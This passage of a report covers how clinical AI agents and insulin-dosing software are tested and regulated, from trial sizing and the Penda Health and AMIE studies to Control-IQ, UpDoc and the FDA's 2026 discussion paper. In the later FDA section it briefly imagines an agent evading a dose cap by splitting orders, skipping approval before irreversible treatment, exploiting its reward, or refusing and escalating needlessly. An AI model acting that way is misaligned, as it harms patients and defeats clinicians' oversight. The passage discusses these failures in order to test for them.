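where *F<sub>i</sub>* is 1 if trial *i* fails and 0 otherwise, *p(x<sub>i</sub>)* is the probability of that situation in use and *q(x<sub>i</sub>)* is its probability in the test. Off-policy evaluation uses similar weights, but here the testers choose *q*, so they can make sure that the situations that matter are well represented.

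Suppose a person runs in front of a delivery robot on 1 trip in 1,000. Testers simulate 10,000 trips and include a runner in half of them. Each trip with a runner gets a weight of 0.001/0.5 = 0.002. If the robot hits 100 of the 5,000 runners and nobody on the other trips, the estimated collision rate is 100 × 0.002 / 10,000, or one in 50,000 trips. Without weights it would be one in 100. Testing with runners at their normal frequency would take about 5 million trips to produce 100 such collisions.

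The estimate is unbiased only if the figure of 1 in 1,000 is right and every situation that could cause a failure has some chance of appearing in the test. The ordinary trips also limit what the testers can claim, because with no collisions in 5,000 of them, the upper bound for that kind of trip is 6 in 10,000, 30 times the estimated risk from runners. Deliberate sampling lets testers measure a known hazard with fewer trips, but they still need many ordinary trips to find hazards that nobody has listed.

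Since doctors can't create emergencies in patients to test an agent, they can add rare allergies or faulty readings to simulated cases. Researchers can also recruit extra high-risk patients for a trial and weight the results to account for the oversampling.

### How large a trial has to be

A randomised trial uses chance to decide who gets the agent's help, so on average the groups are equally ill at the start. This prevents the kind of confounding that Rhee found in the stroke records.

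A trial that finds no significant difference hasn't shown that an agent is safe, because a small trial can easily miss a real difference. A non-inferiority trial instead sets the largest acceptable increase in harm beforehand and tests whether the data rule it out. The number of patients in each group is

$$n = \frac{(z_{\alpha}+z_{\beta})^2 \times 2p(1-p)}{\delta^2}$$

where *p* is the harm rate, which the formula assumes is the same in both groups, and δ is the largest acceptable increase. The value of *z*<sub>α</sub> sets the risk of passing a bad agent, and *z*<sub>β</sub> sets the chance of passing a good one.

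Suppose 2% of patients suffer harm under ordinary care and the hospital would accept an increase of at most 0.5 percentage points, or one more harmed patient in 200. A one-sided 2.5% test gives *z*<sub>α</sub> = 1.96, and 90% power gives *z*<sub>β</sub> = 1.28:

$$n = \frac{(1.96+1.28)^2 \times 2 \times 0.02 \times 0.98}{0.005^2} \approx 16{,}500$$

The trial needs about 33,000 patients in total. Halving the acceptable increase in harm would quadruple that number. If the agent actually cuts harm to 1.5%, only about 3,600 patients per group are needed to rule out the original increase.

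### The Penda Health trial

Few clinical agents have reached this stage. *Clinical AI agents* (Ardic, 2026) found that most of the evidence still consists of technical tests, prototypes and conceptual work. The strongest recent trial of a language model in routine care comes from Penda Health, which runs primary care clinics in Kenya.

Penda's tool, AI Consult, uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to check a clinician's notes during a visit. It shows a green, yellow or red signal and suggests changes, but the clinician can ignore it. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) describes how Penda began cautiously, with an audit of 100 random cases from an earlier version. In a later study of 39,849 visits, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors, according to OpenAI. iAfrica reports that two patients died during that study and that both deaths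 might have been prevented if clinicians had followed the alerts.

The trial in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) tested whether patients did better when clinicians used AI Consult. It randomly assigned 103 clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma in medicine, to work with or without the tool, and enrolled 9,691 patients at 16 clinics between April and July 2025. Research assistants who didn't know the patients' groups phoned them after 3 and 14 days, and a panel of doctors decided which cases were treatment failures. These included unresolved symptoms that led to another visit, unplanned emergency care, missed diagnoses and deaths.

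Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients with the tool and 2.0% without it. After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the estimate reversed to 5 fewer failures per 1,000 patients with the tool, with a 95% interval from 13 fewer to 1 more. The adjustment matters because the groups were spread unevenly across clinics. One clinic contributed 329 patients with the tool and only 24 without it.

The adjusted interval would rule out an increase of 0.5 percentage points, but the interval for the raw percentages extends to about 0.7 points even if every patient counts as independent. Agweyu and colleagues designed the trial to detect a fall in failures from 2% to 1% and had not set a non-inferiority limit beforehand. They warn against treating the result as proof of equal safety.

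They also increased the planned sample by half because patients of the same clinician tend to have similar outcomes. With about 90 patients per clinician, a correlation of only 0.006 between those outcomes is enough to require this increase, according to the formula for reruns.

There were 27 hospital admissions and 6 deaths during the trial, and an independent panel linked none of them to the tool. The panel also reviewed the advice behind 1,000 red alerts and judged 4.2% of it at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of these cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The panel considered their decision justified only 28.4% of the time. Clinicians may have blocked some bad advice, but they also lost some of the benefit of good advice. The trial can't show what would happen if the tool acted on its own.

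Reviewers rated the diagnoses and treatment plans in the notes as more appropriate when clinicians had the tool. But better notes did not lead to a clear improvement in patients' health within two weeks, so a developer who measured only the notes would have overstated the evidence of benefit.

### AMIE and other studies of planning

Google's AMIE, from which g-AMIE was developed, has been tested on real patients in a study without a comparison group. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026), 100 adults chatted with AMIE before an urgent appointment at a Boston clinic, while a doctor watched each conversation live. AMIE chose its questions based on its working diagnoses, then presented a list of possible diagnoses. The patient's own doctor received the transcript.

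AMIE also drafted a plan for tests and treatment, but neither patients nor their doctors saw it. The study therefore tested AMIE's conversation in supervised use and its planning only in shadow operation. AMIE's list of diagnoses included the final diagnosis in 90% of cases. Reviewers who didn't know who wrote each plan found no significant difference in safety between AMIE's plans and the doctors', but they rated the doctors' plans as more practical and cost-effective. The doctors' plans weren't fully independent of AMIE, because most of the doctors had probably read its list.

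The supervisors never had to stop a conversation on safety grounds. Brodeur and colleagues describe three conversations in which a supervisor clarified or corrected something, while Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) reports up to six. With no safety stops in 100 conversations, the upper bound on the rate of such stops is about 3%. But the researchers switched from Gemini 2.5 Pro to the faster Gemini 2.5 Flash after 50 conversations because responses were slow, so each version was tested in only 50 conversations and has an upper bound of about 6%. The study also excluded pregnant patients and mental health complaints.

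Google Research's *Collaborating on a nationwide randomized study of AI in real-world virtual care* describes a larger test with Included Health, a US healthcare provider. The test should provide the comparison group that the Boston study lacked, but Google has not yet published results.

Some trials have tested software that plans treatment, but they tend to be small. The review *Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Healthcare* includes a Canadian study of AI planning for brachytherapy, in which doctors place a radiation source inside the body. The AI's plans were non-inferior and took less time to prepare. However, the study had only 41 patients, so even if none had suffered a particular harm, the true rate of that harm could have been as high as 7%.

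### Waiting for trials and the cost of delay

If an agent works, waiting for a trial also harms patients. The same review cites a US study of 6,848 pneumonia patients in which decision-support software was linked to 38% lower odds of death within 30 days. In Nairobi, a clinical officer told Michigan Public (2026) that AI Consult helped her identify a baby's heart defect she would otherwise have missed. One case can't show how often the tool helps, but some clinics have few alternatives. Agweyu and colleagues report about 0.3 doctors per 1,000 people in sub-Saharan Africa, compared with an average of 3.9 in OECD countries.

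Trial results also go out of date. The Penda trial was published on 26 June 2026 (NIHR Birmingham BRC, *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*, 2026), 14 months after the first patient enrolled. By then, much stronger models than GPT-4o were available.

On the other side, promising tools often turn out to help less than expected, and some harms take a long time to appear. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the prescription pilot. It warned that patients who get refills without an assessment may stay on outdated treatment for months or years, which a count of serious incidents over five months could miss. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) replied that the law allows closely monitored pilots for a limited time so that the state can gather data. The state had received no reports of serious safety incidents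 and let the pilot continue, as News From The States reports. Doctronic expects to move soon to fully automated refills, according to Perrone (2026), in *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*

A health system can reduce this conflict by running the trial during the rollout. If it can't install an agent everywhere at once, it can introduce it to clinics in random order and compare clinics that have it with those still waiting during the same weeks. Including more clinics also shortens a trial. Penda's 16 clinics enrolled about 800 patients a week. At that pace, the 33,000-patient trial would take about 41 weeks, or 62 with Penda's allowance for patients who share a clinician. With about 80 similar clinics, the 62 weeks would fall to about 12.

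This approach suits a tool like AI Consult, which clinicians can ignore. The case for waiting is stronger for an agent that gives drugs without approval, because a fault could injure many patients before anyone notices a pattern. Even 33,000 patients would be too few to detect some harms. If an agent caused a fatal error in 1 of every 10,000 patients, there would be a 19% chance of seeing none among the 16,500 who received its help. Agweyu and colleagues cite simulations in which a trial needed more than 100,000 patients to detect modest differences in rare events, such as deaths in primary care. Hospitals would therefore have to keep recording these events after the agent enters routine use.

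## How insulin-dosing software was authorised

Few planning agents have been through large trials, but regulators have accepted software that chooses insulin doses without a clinician approving each one. People with type 1 diabetes can't make insulin, the hormone that moves glucose from the blood into the body's cells, so they get it from injections or a pump. Too much insulin can lower blood glucose far enough to cause seizures, coma or death. Too little can cause ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood, and over the years it damages the eyes, kidneys and heart.

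An automated insulin delivery system links a glucose sensor under the skin to a pump, and software decides how much insulin the pump gives. In *Models, Devices, Properties, and Verification of Artificial Pancreas Systems*, Kushner, Bequette and colleagues compare this to driving a car that has an accelerator but no brakes. Insulin from a pump takes 15 to 20 minutes to start working, peaks after about 75 minutes and can stay in the body for three to five hours. The software can't remove that insulin and can only stop giving more and wait for the liver to release glucose, so a good dose depends on what the glucose level will be in a few hours.

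### One step of a predictive controller

Many of these systems use predictive control, which is also common in robotics. For insulin, it works as follows:

1. The software reads the sensor, typically every five minutes.
2. It forecasts the patient's glucose under different possible doses, taking into account the insulin that is still active.
3. It gives each forecast a cost and finds the doses with the lowest cost, within a maximum.
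4. The pump delivers the first dose.
5. At the next reading, the software drops the rest of the plan and starts again.

A simple cost function for an extra dose of *u* units is

$$J(u) = \sum_{i=1}^{3}\left(\hat{G}_i(u) - 110\right)^2 + 200\,(u - u_{\text{last}})^2$$

where *Ĝ<sub>i</sub>* is the forecast after *i* hours in milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL), 110 is the target and *u*<sub>last</sub> is the previous extra dose. The first part penalises distance from the target, and the second penalises sudden changes in the dose.

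Suppose a patient's glucose is 160 and would stay there without extra insulin. Each extra unit lowers it by 10 after one hour, 30 after two and 50 after three. The previous extra dose was zero.

| Extra insulin | Forecast after 1, 2 and 3 hours | Cost of distance from target | Cost of changing the dose | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 units | 160, 160, 160 | 7,500 | 0 | 7,500 |
| 1 unit | 150, 130, 110 | 2,000 | 200 | 2,200 |
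| 2 units | 140, 100, 60 | 3,500 | 800 | 4,300 |

The pump gives one unit. Five minutes later, the sensor still shows about 160 mg/dL. Software that responded only to this reading would give another unit, and four such doses in 15 minutes would eventually lower glucose by 200 mg/dL, which is more than the patient's current level. The predictive controller includes the first unit in its new forecast. It calculates a penalty of about 2,200 for giving nothing more now and about 3,500 for giving another unit, so it waits.

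The length of the horizon also affects the dose. If the controller forecast only one hour ahead, the three totals would be 2,500, 1,800 and 1,700. It would choose two units, and glucose would fall to 60 two hours after the forecast ended.

This cost function also treats 60 and 160 as equally bad, although 60 is far more dangerous. Kushner and colleagues describe several remedies. One controller plans four hours ahead in 16 steps and is designed to lower high glucose slowly but correct low glucose quickly. Others target a range, such as 80 to 140, or limit the probability of a low reading.

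### Which products plan

*Automated insulin delivery in older adults with type 1 diabetes* (Galeano, Mobilia and colleagues, 2026) lists four commercial systems that use predictive control: CamAPS FX, Omnipod 5, DBLG1 and Control-IQ. The MiniMed 780G instead uses proportional-integral-derivative (PID) control, a formula that combines how far glucose is from the target, how far it has been from the target in the past and how fast it is changing. PID control doesn't compare possible futures. The MD-Logic system uses rules that imitate clinicians' decisions, and the iLet adapts its doses to the patient, starting from body weight alone.

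It isn't clear that planning gives better results. Kushner and colleagues cite a 20-person trial in which predictive control kept glucose in range for longer than PID control, but the trial lasted only 27.5 hours. Galeano and colleagues found no randomised trials that directly compared commercial systems. *Automating insulin delivery through pump and continuous glucose monitoring connectivity* reports that manufacturers keep the details of their algorithms secret. Outside researchers therefore can't inspect the cost functions and have to judge each system by how it performs.

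### The simulator that replaced animal tests

In January 2008, the FDA accepted a computer simulator of type 1 diabetes as a substitute for animal tests of insulin-dosing algorithms. *In Silico Preclinical Trials* (Kovatchev, Breton and colleagues, 2009) describes its 300 virtual patients: 100 adults, 100 adolescents and 100 children. Each is a set of equations with 26 adjustable parameters, such as how strongly insulin reduces the liver's output of glucose. The developers chose the parameters to cover the variation among real patients. They also simulated the delays and errors of three sensors and the behaviour of two pumps.

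The developers then checked that the simulated patients' responses to insulin varied as much as real patients' do, and that the simulator could reproduce glucose curves from studies of children and adults. In April 2008, the FDA relied on simulations alone when it allowed a human trial of a dosing algorithm. The University of Virginia, where some of the developers worked, says this cut development time from several years to six months.

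The simulator had to be better than a small animal study, which shows little about how people differ from one another. It didn't have to predict how well an algorithm would work in patients. Kovatchev and colleagues stress that simulation is not a substitute for clinical trials. Their model assumed, for example, that a person's sensitivity to insulin stays the same all day.

The diabetes simulator still had a much firmer basis than the sepsis simulator ICU-Sepsis, which relies on guesses about the effects of treatments that doctors rarely give. Diabetes researchers can give volunteers a known meal and a known dose of insulin, then measure how their glucose changes.

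### The trials of Control-IQ and Omnipod 5

*Six-Month Randomized, Multicenter Trial of Closed-Loop Control in Type 1 Diabetes* (Brown, Kovatchev and colleagues, 2019) reports the main trial of Control-IQ, in which 168 people were randomly assigned to six months of using either Control-IQ or a sensor and pump without it. The main outcome was time in range, the share of time that glucose stayed between 70 and 180 mg/dL.

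| | Control-IQ (112 people) | Sensor and pump (56 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Time in range before the trial | 61% | 59% |
| Time in range during the trial | 71% | 59% |
| Time below 70 mg/dL during the trial | 1.58% | 2.25% |
| Severe low-glucose events | 0 | 0 |
| Cases of ketoacidosis | 1 | 0 |

After adjustment, Control-IQ increased time in range by 11 percentage points (95% interval 9 to 14), or about 2.6 hours a day. The evidence on severe low blood sugar, in which a person needs help because of altered consciousness, is much weaker. None of the 112 people using Control-IQ had an episode, but the true rate could still be as high as 2.6% of patients every six months. The comparison group had no episodes either, so the trial couldn't show whether Control-IQ prevents them.

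#### The software error of March 2019

About eight months after the first patients joined, the trial team found a fault in the Control-IQ software. In certain situations, the software wrongly stopped insulin for up to several hours or gave a wrong dose when delivery restarted. Brown and colleagues report that the team suspended automated dosing for 33 patients until a software update was ready, a median of 14 days. Meanwhile, these patients used their pumps without automated dosing. None had a serious adverse event.

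None of the testing before the trial had found this fault. A simulator that tests a dosing algorithm doesn't necessarily test the rest of the software, such as the part that restarts the pump. The trial also provides limited evidence about the corrected version, because the last patients were due to finish in early April and can have used that version for only a few weeks of the trial.

#### Omnipod 5

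Insulet, the maker of Omnipod 5, first ran a two-week study of 36 people, 16 of whom spent the first two days under supervision in a hotel or rented house. The main study followed 240 people for 13 weeks and had no comparison group. Time in range rose from 52.5% to 68.0% in children and from 64.7% to 73.9% in adolescents and adults, according to the FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* for the device.

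Three people had severe lows, or about 5 for every 100 years of use. The investigators didn't attribute these to the automated dosing, but the FDA judged the study too small to assess such events. It cleared the device and said it would order a further study of patients who used it after launch.

Omnipod 5 also has a simple fallback that limits insulin to the background rate programmed by the user or doctor if the software receives no sensor data for 20 minutes. This can't protect a patient from wrong sensor readings that arrive on time. For example, the drug hydroxyurea can make the sensor read too high, which could lead the system to give a dangerous amount of insulin. According to the instructions, people who take it should not use automated dosing.

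#### Evidence after launch

Later evidence on Control-IQ is mostly reassuring. *Daytime and nighttime glycemic control with control-IQ technology vs. standard therapy* combined seven randomised trials and found that time in range rose by 11.75 percentage points, though time below 70 mg/dL during the day didn't clearly improve. In *Real-World Use of Control-IQ Technology Is Associated with a Lower Rate*, users had fewer severe lows and cases of ketoacidosis over 12 months than expected from historical figures. That comparison is weaker than a randomised one because sensors and other parts of diabetes care have also improved.

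### The special controls

The FDA divides medical devices into three classes by risk. Class III devices carry the highest risk and normally need full approval. For class II devices, the FDA can set special controls, which are requirements for a particular type of device. Healio's *FDA authorizes marketing of first interoperable insulin dosing controller* (2019) reports that the FDA had previously approved automated insulin-dosing software only as part of complete class III systems.

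In December 2019, the agency put Control-IQ in class II as a separate controller that works with compatible sensors and pumps. This opened a shorter route, called 510(k), for similar products. A manufacturer using it must show that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market, known as the predicate. Insulet used Control-IQ as the predicate for Omnipod 5.

The FDA's *Classification of the Interoperable Automated Glycemic Controller* (2022) wrote the special controls into US regulations as 21 CFR 862.1356. These are the main ones:

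| Subject | What the manufacturer must provide |
|---|---|
| Dosing | Clinical data from the intended patients in realistic situations |
| Rare harms | Data collected after launch, if the FDA considers this necessary |
| Users | A study showing that intended users can operate the device safely |
| Lost connections | Tests showing that treatment stays safe when the sensor or pump disconnects and reconnects |
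| Hazards | An analysis that links every hazard to a tested safeguard |
| Equipment | Specifications for the sensor, the pump and the device that runs the software |
| Records | A log of commands, malfunctions, alarms and lost connections |

Together these resemble a safety case. The rule doesn't prescribe a type of algorithm, so a predictive controller and a PID controller have to meet the same requirements.

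### UpDoc

UpDoc is an app for adults with type 2 diabetes. Patients report their glucose, meals, symptoms and insulin use by typing or speaking, and the app tells them how much insulin to take. The FDA (2025) cleared it on 23 December 2025.

McGuireWoods' *A Pathway for Clinical AI Developers Opens* reports that the company announced the clearance in June 2026 and described the product as the first medical device software with patient-facing language models. The FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* for UpDoc mentions voice and text but not language models. According to the summary, the software calculates doses from a plan set by the patient's healthcare provider, who chooses the insulin, the starting and maximum doses, the glucose target and the rule for adjusting the dose. The software uses the conversation to collect the numbers for this calculation and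 pass on the result.

The software can't change the insulin dose by more than 20% in one adjustment unless the provider sets a different limit. It can raise the dose only every 3 to 10 days, depending on the insulin, but can lower it daily. If a patient reports a symptom that the plan doesn't cover, the app locks and tells the patient to seek medical attention.

A limit on each step is not enough without the provider's maximum dose. Four increases of 20% would take a dose of 20 units to about 41, and at the shortest interval the fourth increase could come nine days after the first.

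#### Clearance without a clinical trial

UpDoc advises patients and doesn't control a pump, so the special controls for automated controllers don't apply. The FDA cleared it under a regulation that covers drug dose calculators, with an older insulin calculator called d-Nav as the predicate. The decision summary lists clinical studies as "Not applicable". The evidence consists of software documentation, a risk analysis, a cybersecurity review and human-factors tests of whether patients and clinicians could carry out the important tasks safely.

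This is reasonable evidence for the calculation, which always gives the same dose for the same inputs and plan. It is weaker evidence for the conversation, which is the main new part, because d-Nav patients entered their data on a keypad. Suppose a patient says "one fifteen" and the app records 150. If the target range is 80 to 130, the software may correctly apply the plan to the wrong number and raise a dose that should stay the same. The dose limits would restrict the harm, and a plan that averages several readings would reduce it further.

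The decision summary gives no error rate for the conversation. To show a rate below 1 in 10,000, UpDoc would need about a month of error-free daily readings from 1,000 patients, even if the readings were independent.

#### The Stanford trial

A similar system had already been tested in a small randomised trial. For *Use of Voice-Based Conversational Artificial Intelligence for Basal Insulin Prescription Management*, Nayak, Vakili and colleagues (2023) recruited 32 patients with type 2 diabetes from Stanford clinics. Half of them talked each day to an Amazon smart speaker, which asked for their glucose and insulin use and told them what dose to take. As in UpDoc, a clinician chose the plan and fixed rules calculated each dose.

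Patients with the speaker reached the right dose after a median of 15 days, while fewer than half of the other patients reached it within the eight-week trial. This was probably mainly because the speaker adjusted doses far more often, an average of 7.3 times compared with 1.6. Nobody in either group had severe low blood sugar, but only 16 people used the speaker, so the true rate for its users could be as high as 17%.

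The trial wasn't part of the clinical evidence for UpDoc's clearance, since the company wrote in its summary that "No clinical testing was performed". The trial supports the general idea that frequent adjustments under a doctor's plan can help patients. It can't show how accurately UpDoc's conversation component records what patients say, because the trial used Amazon's Alexa. It also covered only once-daily background insulin, while UpDoc supports 14 insulin products, including some for mealtimes.

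### Approving changes in advance

Software changes often, and a significant change to a cleared device normally needs a new submission to the FDA. A predetermined change control plan avoids this for changes that the agency has already reviewed:

1. The manufacturer lists the changes it may want to make, how it will test each one and what results count as a pass.
2. The FDA reviews this plan together with the device.
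3. After clearance, the manufacturer makes a listed change and runs the agreed tests.
4. If the change passes, the manufacturer can release it without a new submission. It must also document the change and tell users about it.
5. If a change falls outside the plan, the manufacturer has to work out whether it needs a new submission.

UpDoc's plan covers five kinds of change:

| Kind of change | Example |
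|---|---|
| Default settings and definitions | A new maximum for the dose that providers can set |
| Insulin products | A newly approved insulin |
| Dosing features | Doses based on the carbohydrate in a meal |
| User interface | Instructions in Spanish |
| Ways to enter data | Readings from a new glucose sensor |

Every change must pass all the automated tests and keep the dosing logic deterministic, meaning the same inputs always produce the same dose. Imported readings must match manually entered ones exactly, and the tests must show no errors in unit conversion. Some countries measure glucose in millimoles per litre instead of milligrams per decilitre (126 mg/dL is 7.0 mmol/L), so a conversion error could lead to a dangerous dose.

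Deterministic software makes such strict requirements practical. If glucose readings are whole numbers from 20 to 600 mg/dL, testers can check the conversion of all 581, but they can't check every sentence a patient might say. UpDoc's published categories don't explicitly include replacing the language model, even though a new model could interpret patients' words differently.

The plan also lets the company raise the maximum dose that providers may set, one of the main safeguards, after its own tests and a review by clinical experts. Letting the company make such changes under the plan can bring a new insulin or a safer default to patients sooner. However, the FDA has to judge the tests before anyone has built the change, and it then relies on the company to run them properly.

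Change control plans aren't limited to fixed rules. The FDA's *510(k) Premarket Notification* (2025) record for Control-IQ+, a newer version of Control-IQ, shows that the agency also authorised a plan for that product. The record doesn't list the changes the plan allows.

### Why insulin was a manageable case

The controller needs little computation. The cost function lets standard methods find the best sequence of doses without searching all of the roughly 43 million possible sequences (3 possible doses at each of 16 steps). *Diabetes Technology*, a review of the field, reports that a computer could simulate a full day of automated dosing in under two seconds. If the controller makes a decision every five minutes, each decision takes less than 7 milliseconds of the five minutes available, including the time to simulate the patient.

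Frequent measurement also helps, because the sensor shows within an hour or two whether a forecast was wrong, and the controller can reduce or stop the insulin before the error grows. A sepsis planner that acts every four hours and learns from whether patients survive gets far less feedback.

The score is also close to the outcome. Low glucose is dangerous in itself, and trials can measure time in range directly with the same kind of sensor that the controller uses. Time in range is still a proxy, because six months of good readings can't prove that a patient will avoid kidney disease decades later, and sensor errors affect both the dosing and the trial results.

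Finally, the planner has few ways to exploit errors in its score. It can only choose an amount of insulin between zero and a maximum, so a longer search can't find a strange combination of treatments. If the software fails, the pump can return to a background rate that a doctor has already approved, whereas sepsis treatment has no equivalent fallback.

### Where the precedent stops

The authorisations don't cover all insulin dosing. In its summary, the FDA warns against using Omnipod 5's automated dosing in pregnant women, people on dialysis and critically ill patients, because nobody had tested its safety in these groups. Galeano and colleagues also note that trials have included few frail older adults. Most systems don't manage diabetes alone, because they still depend on the patient to enter the carbohydrate in each meal.

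Learned dosing policies have less evidence behind them than the cleared controllers. *A Hybrid Closed-Loop Blood Glucose Control Algorithm with a Safety Limiter* (2026) combines predictive control with reinforcement learning, in which software learns a policy from rewards, and tests the result on 20 simulated patients. Such a test could help to justify a first human trial, as simulations did in 2008. But Control-IQ later needed a six-month trial before the FDA authorised it, and that trial exposed a serious software fault.

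UpDoc's clearance covers a calculation that a clinician has set up in advance, and its change control plan requires the company to keep it that way. The clearance is therefore not a precedent for a language model that chooses treatment. A model that compared several drugs and selected one would be a different product, with many more possible actions and no equivalent of a 20% limit on each change.

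## What medical regulators may ask of agents that plan

UpDoc's clearance covers a fixed calculation, so it leaves open what a regulator would require of an agent that chooses the treatment itself. The FDA has started to consult on this. Its discussion paper *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, issued on 18 August 2026, contains 26 questions, some of them about agents that plan and carry out several steps.

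The FDA's paper is a discussion paper, not draft or final guidance. It doesn't propose a policy change or tell companies what evidence to submit, and it leaves open whether the agency would need new legal powers. Formal policy could be months or years away, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). The law firm points out that the FDA published a similar paper on AI devices in 2019 and an action plan in 2021, but didn't issue the main guidance until years later. In the meantime, the agency made policy through decisions on individual products, accepting the first predetermined change control plans as early as 2020.

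The FDA's proposals cover only medical devices. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) explains that an agent may count as a device if it controls another device or takes clinically significant action, while agents that coordinate care or write notes may not. Observers disagree about whether a regulated generative AI device is already on sale. MedTech Dive reported none, but Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), a summary by a consultancy that helps companies through FDA review, counts UpDoc as one.

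### Two measures of risk

The FDA is considering a grid with two axes. One describes how independently the software acts, in four levels:

1. It gives information without pointing to an action, such as a score for the risk of heart disease.
2. It directs someone towards an action, such as going to an emergency department.
3. It takes action under a clinician's supervision.
4. It takes action by itself.

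The other axis is how much harm relying on a wrong output could cause, from limited to severe. The FDA would expect more evidence for software that ranks high on both.

Two of the example agents in Innolitics' summary act with equal independence. One prescribes antibiotics for confirmed strep throat, and the other starts a thrombolytic, a drug that dissolves blood clots, for a stroke. The second ranks higher because a thrombolytic can limit the damage if a clot caused the stroke but can kill the patient if the cause was bleeding. The antibiotic would also be dangerous for someone severely allergic to it, so the first agent's lower rank depends on a reliable allergy check.

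Software can rank high without taking any action. The FDA's examples include advising whether chest pain needs emergency care and how to adjust background insulin. Adding "talk to your doctor" would not make such advice less directive. The agency would also judge a conversation by where it is likely to lead, because a chatbot may start with general information and end by telling the patient what to do.

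An agent can err by being too cautious as well as too relaxed. If it sends everyone to hospital, it will not miss an emergency, but Hall Render lists unnecessary care, anxiety and lost trust among the possible results.

In *Regulating a Moving Target*, Lenz (2026) compares the grid with the usual approach to device risk, which combines the probability of harm with its severity. As software becomes more independent, people have fewer chances to catch its errors, so harm becomes more likely. Supervised software therefore ranks as safer because a clinician is present, but doctors' ability to catch errors varies so much that a developer should have to measure it before claiming the lower-risk position.

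Covington notes that the FDA hasn't said how much evidence each part of the grid would require, or how the grid relates to the three existing classes of medical device.

### Ten things to test

Before a device goes on sale, the FDA might assess it somewhat as medical schools and licensing boards assess doctors. The agency reasons that nobody tests a doctor on every case they might meet, and nobody can test software on every sentence a patient might type. A developer would first run a large set of tests without patients, which the FDA calls benchmarking. The developer would choose from ten elements according to the device's use and risk:

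| Element | What testers might examine |
|---|---|
| Recognising danger | Urgent cases that the device misses or escalates too late, and harmless ones that it escalates |
| Staying within its role | Attempts to manipulate it, gradual drift in long conversations, needless refusals |
| Handling uncertainty | False confidence about disputed or outdated information |
| Clinical knowledge | Current guidelines, drug interactions, patients with special needs |
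| Gathering information | Missing follow-up questions, settling on a diagnosis too early |
| Calculation | Doses based on weight or kidney function, unit conversions, implausible values |
| Communication | Unclear or coercive language, users who trust the device too much |
| Reliability | Repeated runs, reworded questions, information in a different order |
| Differences between groups | Age and other demographics, accents, levels of literacy |
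| Agentic behaviour | Planning within safe limits, recognising tool errors, human checkpoints before irreversible actions |

The calculation tests would cover errors like that of the insulin chatbot that mistook pounds for kilograms. Developers would set the scoring rules and pass marks in advance. The FDA would require the judges, including any language models, to be independent of both the device's developer and the supplier of the underlying model.

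The agentic element matters most for a planner. Take an agent that treats strokes:

- **Planning within safe limits.** Testers could set a maximum dose and check whether the agent gets around it, for example by ordering two smaller doses.
- **Recognising tool errors.** The hospital's software could return yesterday's brain scan. The agent should notice the date and request the new one.
- **Human checkpoints.** The agent should ask a doctor before it gives the thrombolytic, because nobody can take the drug back out of the patient's blood.

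A test of the third skill measures how often the agent asks for approval before an irreversible action. Even if it asks in all of 500 independent tests, it could still fail to ask 0.6% of the time. At that rate, an agent that took 1,000 irreversible actions a year at a hospital might take six without approval. A developer could instead build the checkpoint into separate software, like the lunar rover's check, so that the pump stays locked until a doctor approves. Testers would then need to show that the lock works and that the list of irreversible actions is complete.

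Checkpoints also take time, and a stroke patient loses brain tissue while waiting. A developer would have to show that a doctor can respond quickly enough, and would also have to decide what happens if nobody answers.

### Time, computation and reward

The proposed tests barely cover timing. Innolitics' summary of the ten elements mentions it only once, as "time to escalation" in a case that is getting worse. This probably means how far a conversation goes before the device tells a patient to seek help, not how long the computer takes to respond. The summary lists no tests of the compute budget, the server load or the reward that a planner maximises.

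One of the FDA's general principles could cover part of this gap. The agency would evaluate "the final user-facing device, as configured and intended to be deployed", not the language model alone. A limit on reasoning tokens or the number of candidates is part of a device's configuration, so a developer should test with the limits that patients will encounter. Server load is a condition of use and fits less clearly under this principle.

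The reward is harder to cover. An agent could pass every test of clinical knowledge and still choose treatments that its critic scores too highly, so a developer would also need to test the plans that the search selects.

### Clinical confirmation

The FDA accepts that benchmarks may not show how a device performs in use. It describes five ways to confirm the results, which Innolitics lists in order of increasing rigour and exposure of patients:

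1. The developer runs the device on records of real patients.
2. The device runs in shadow operation in a working clinic.
3. Trained actors play patients and interact with the device.
4. Clinicians judge its outputs on real cases.
5. Researchers follow patients in a prospective study, which may be a randomised trial.

The FDA doesn't think every device needs a prospective study. But if an agent chooses treatments, only a study in which patients receive those treatments can directly measure their effect. The other four methods still work well for finding bad recommendations before they harm anyone.

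The result also depends on what the device is compared with. The FDA suggests the consensus of a panel of qualified clinicians, or "a median clinician in practice". Digital Health Insights' *FDA floats "board exam" model for regulating GenAI medical devices* (2026) reports that the agency might test the clinician and device together if clinicians will use the device as an aid.

Matching typical practice can be a low standard. Doctors in the AI Clinician's records often left very low blood pressure untreated, and not always deliberately, so an agent that matched them could do the same. A panel of experts would set a higher standard, but its members may disagree about the unusual patients for whom a planner would be most useful.

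### Less evidence before sale, more monitoring afterwards

The most contentious idea in the paper, which the FDA is considering, is to "accept greater premarket uncertainty" about a device's benefits and risks if the developer monitors it more closely after launch, as Axios' *FDA considers assessing AI devices like doctors* (2026) reports. The developer might repeat the benchmarks regularly, have independent clinicians review a sample of real outputs, and look for gradual changes in performance.

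Innolitics, which lobbied for this trade, argues that a premarket study tests one version of the software in one group of patients, months before launch. Monitoring continues as the software changes and can catch failures nobody predicted. It also spares small companies a large expense before they have any income. The American Hospital Association suggested in an earlier consultation that detailed monitoring plans could speed up clearance, according to 24x7.

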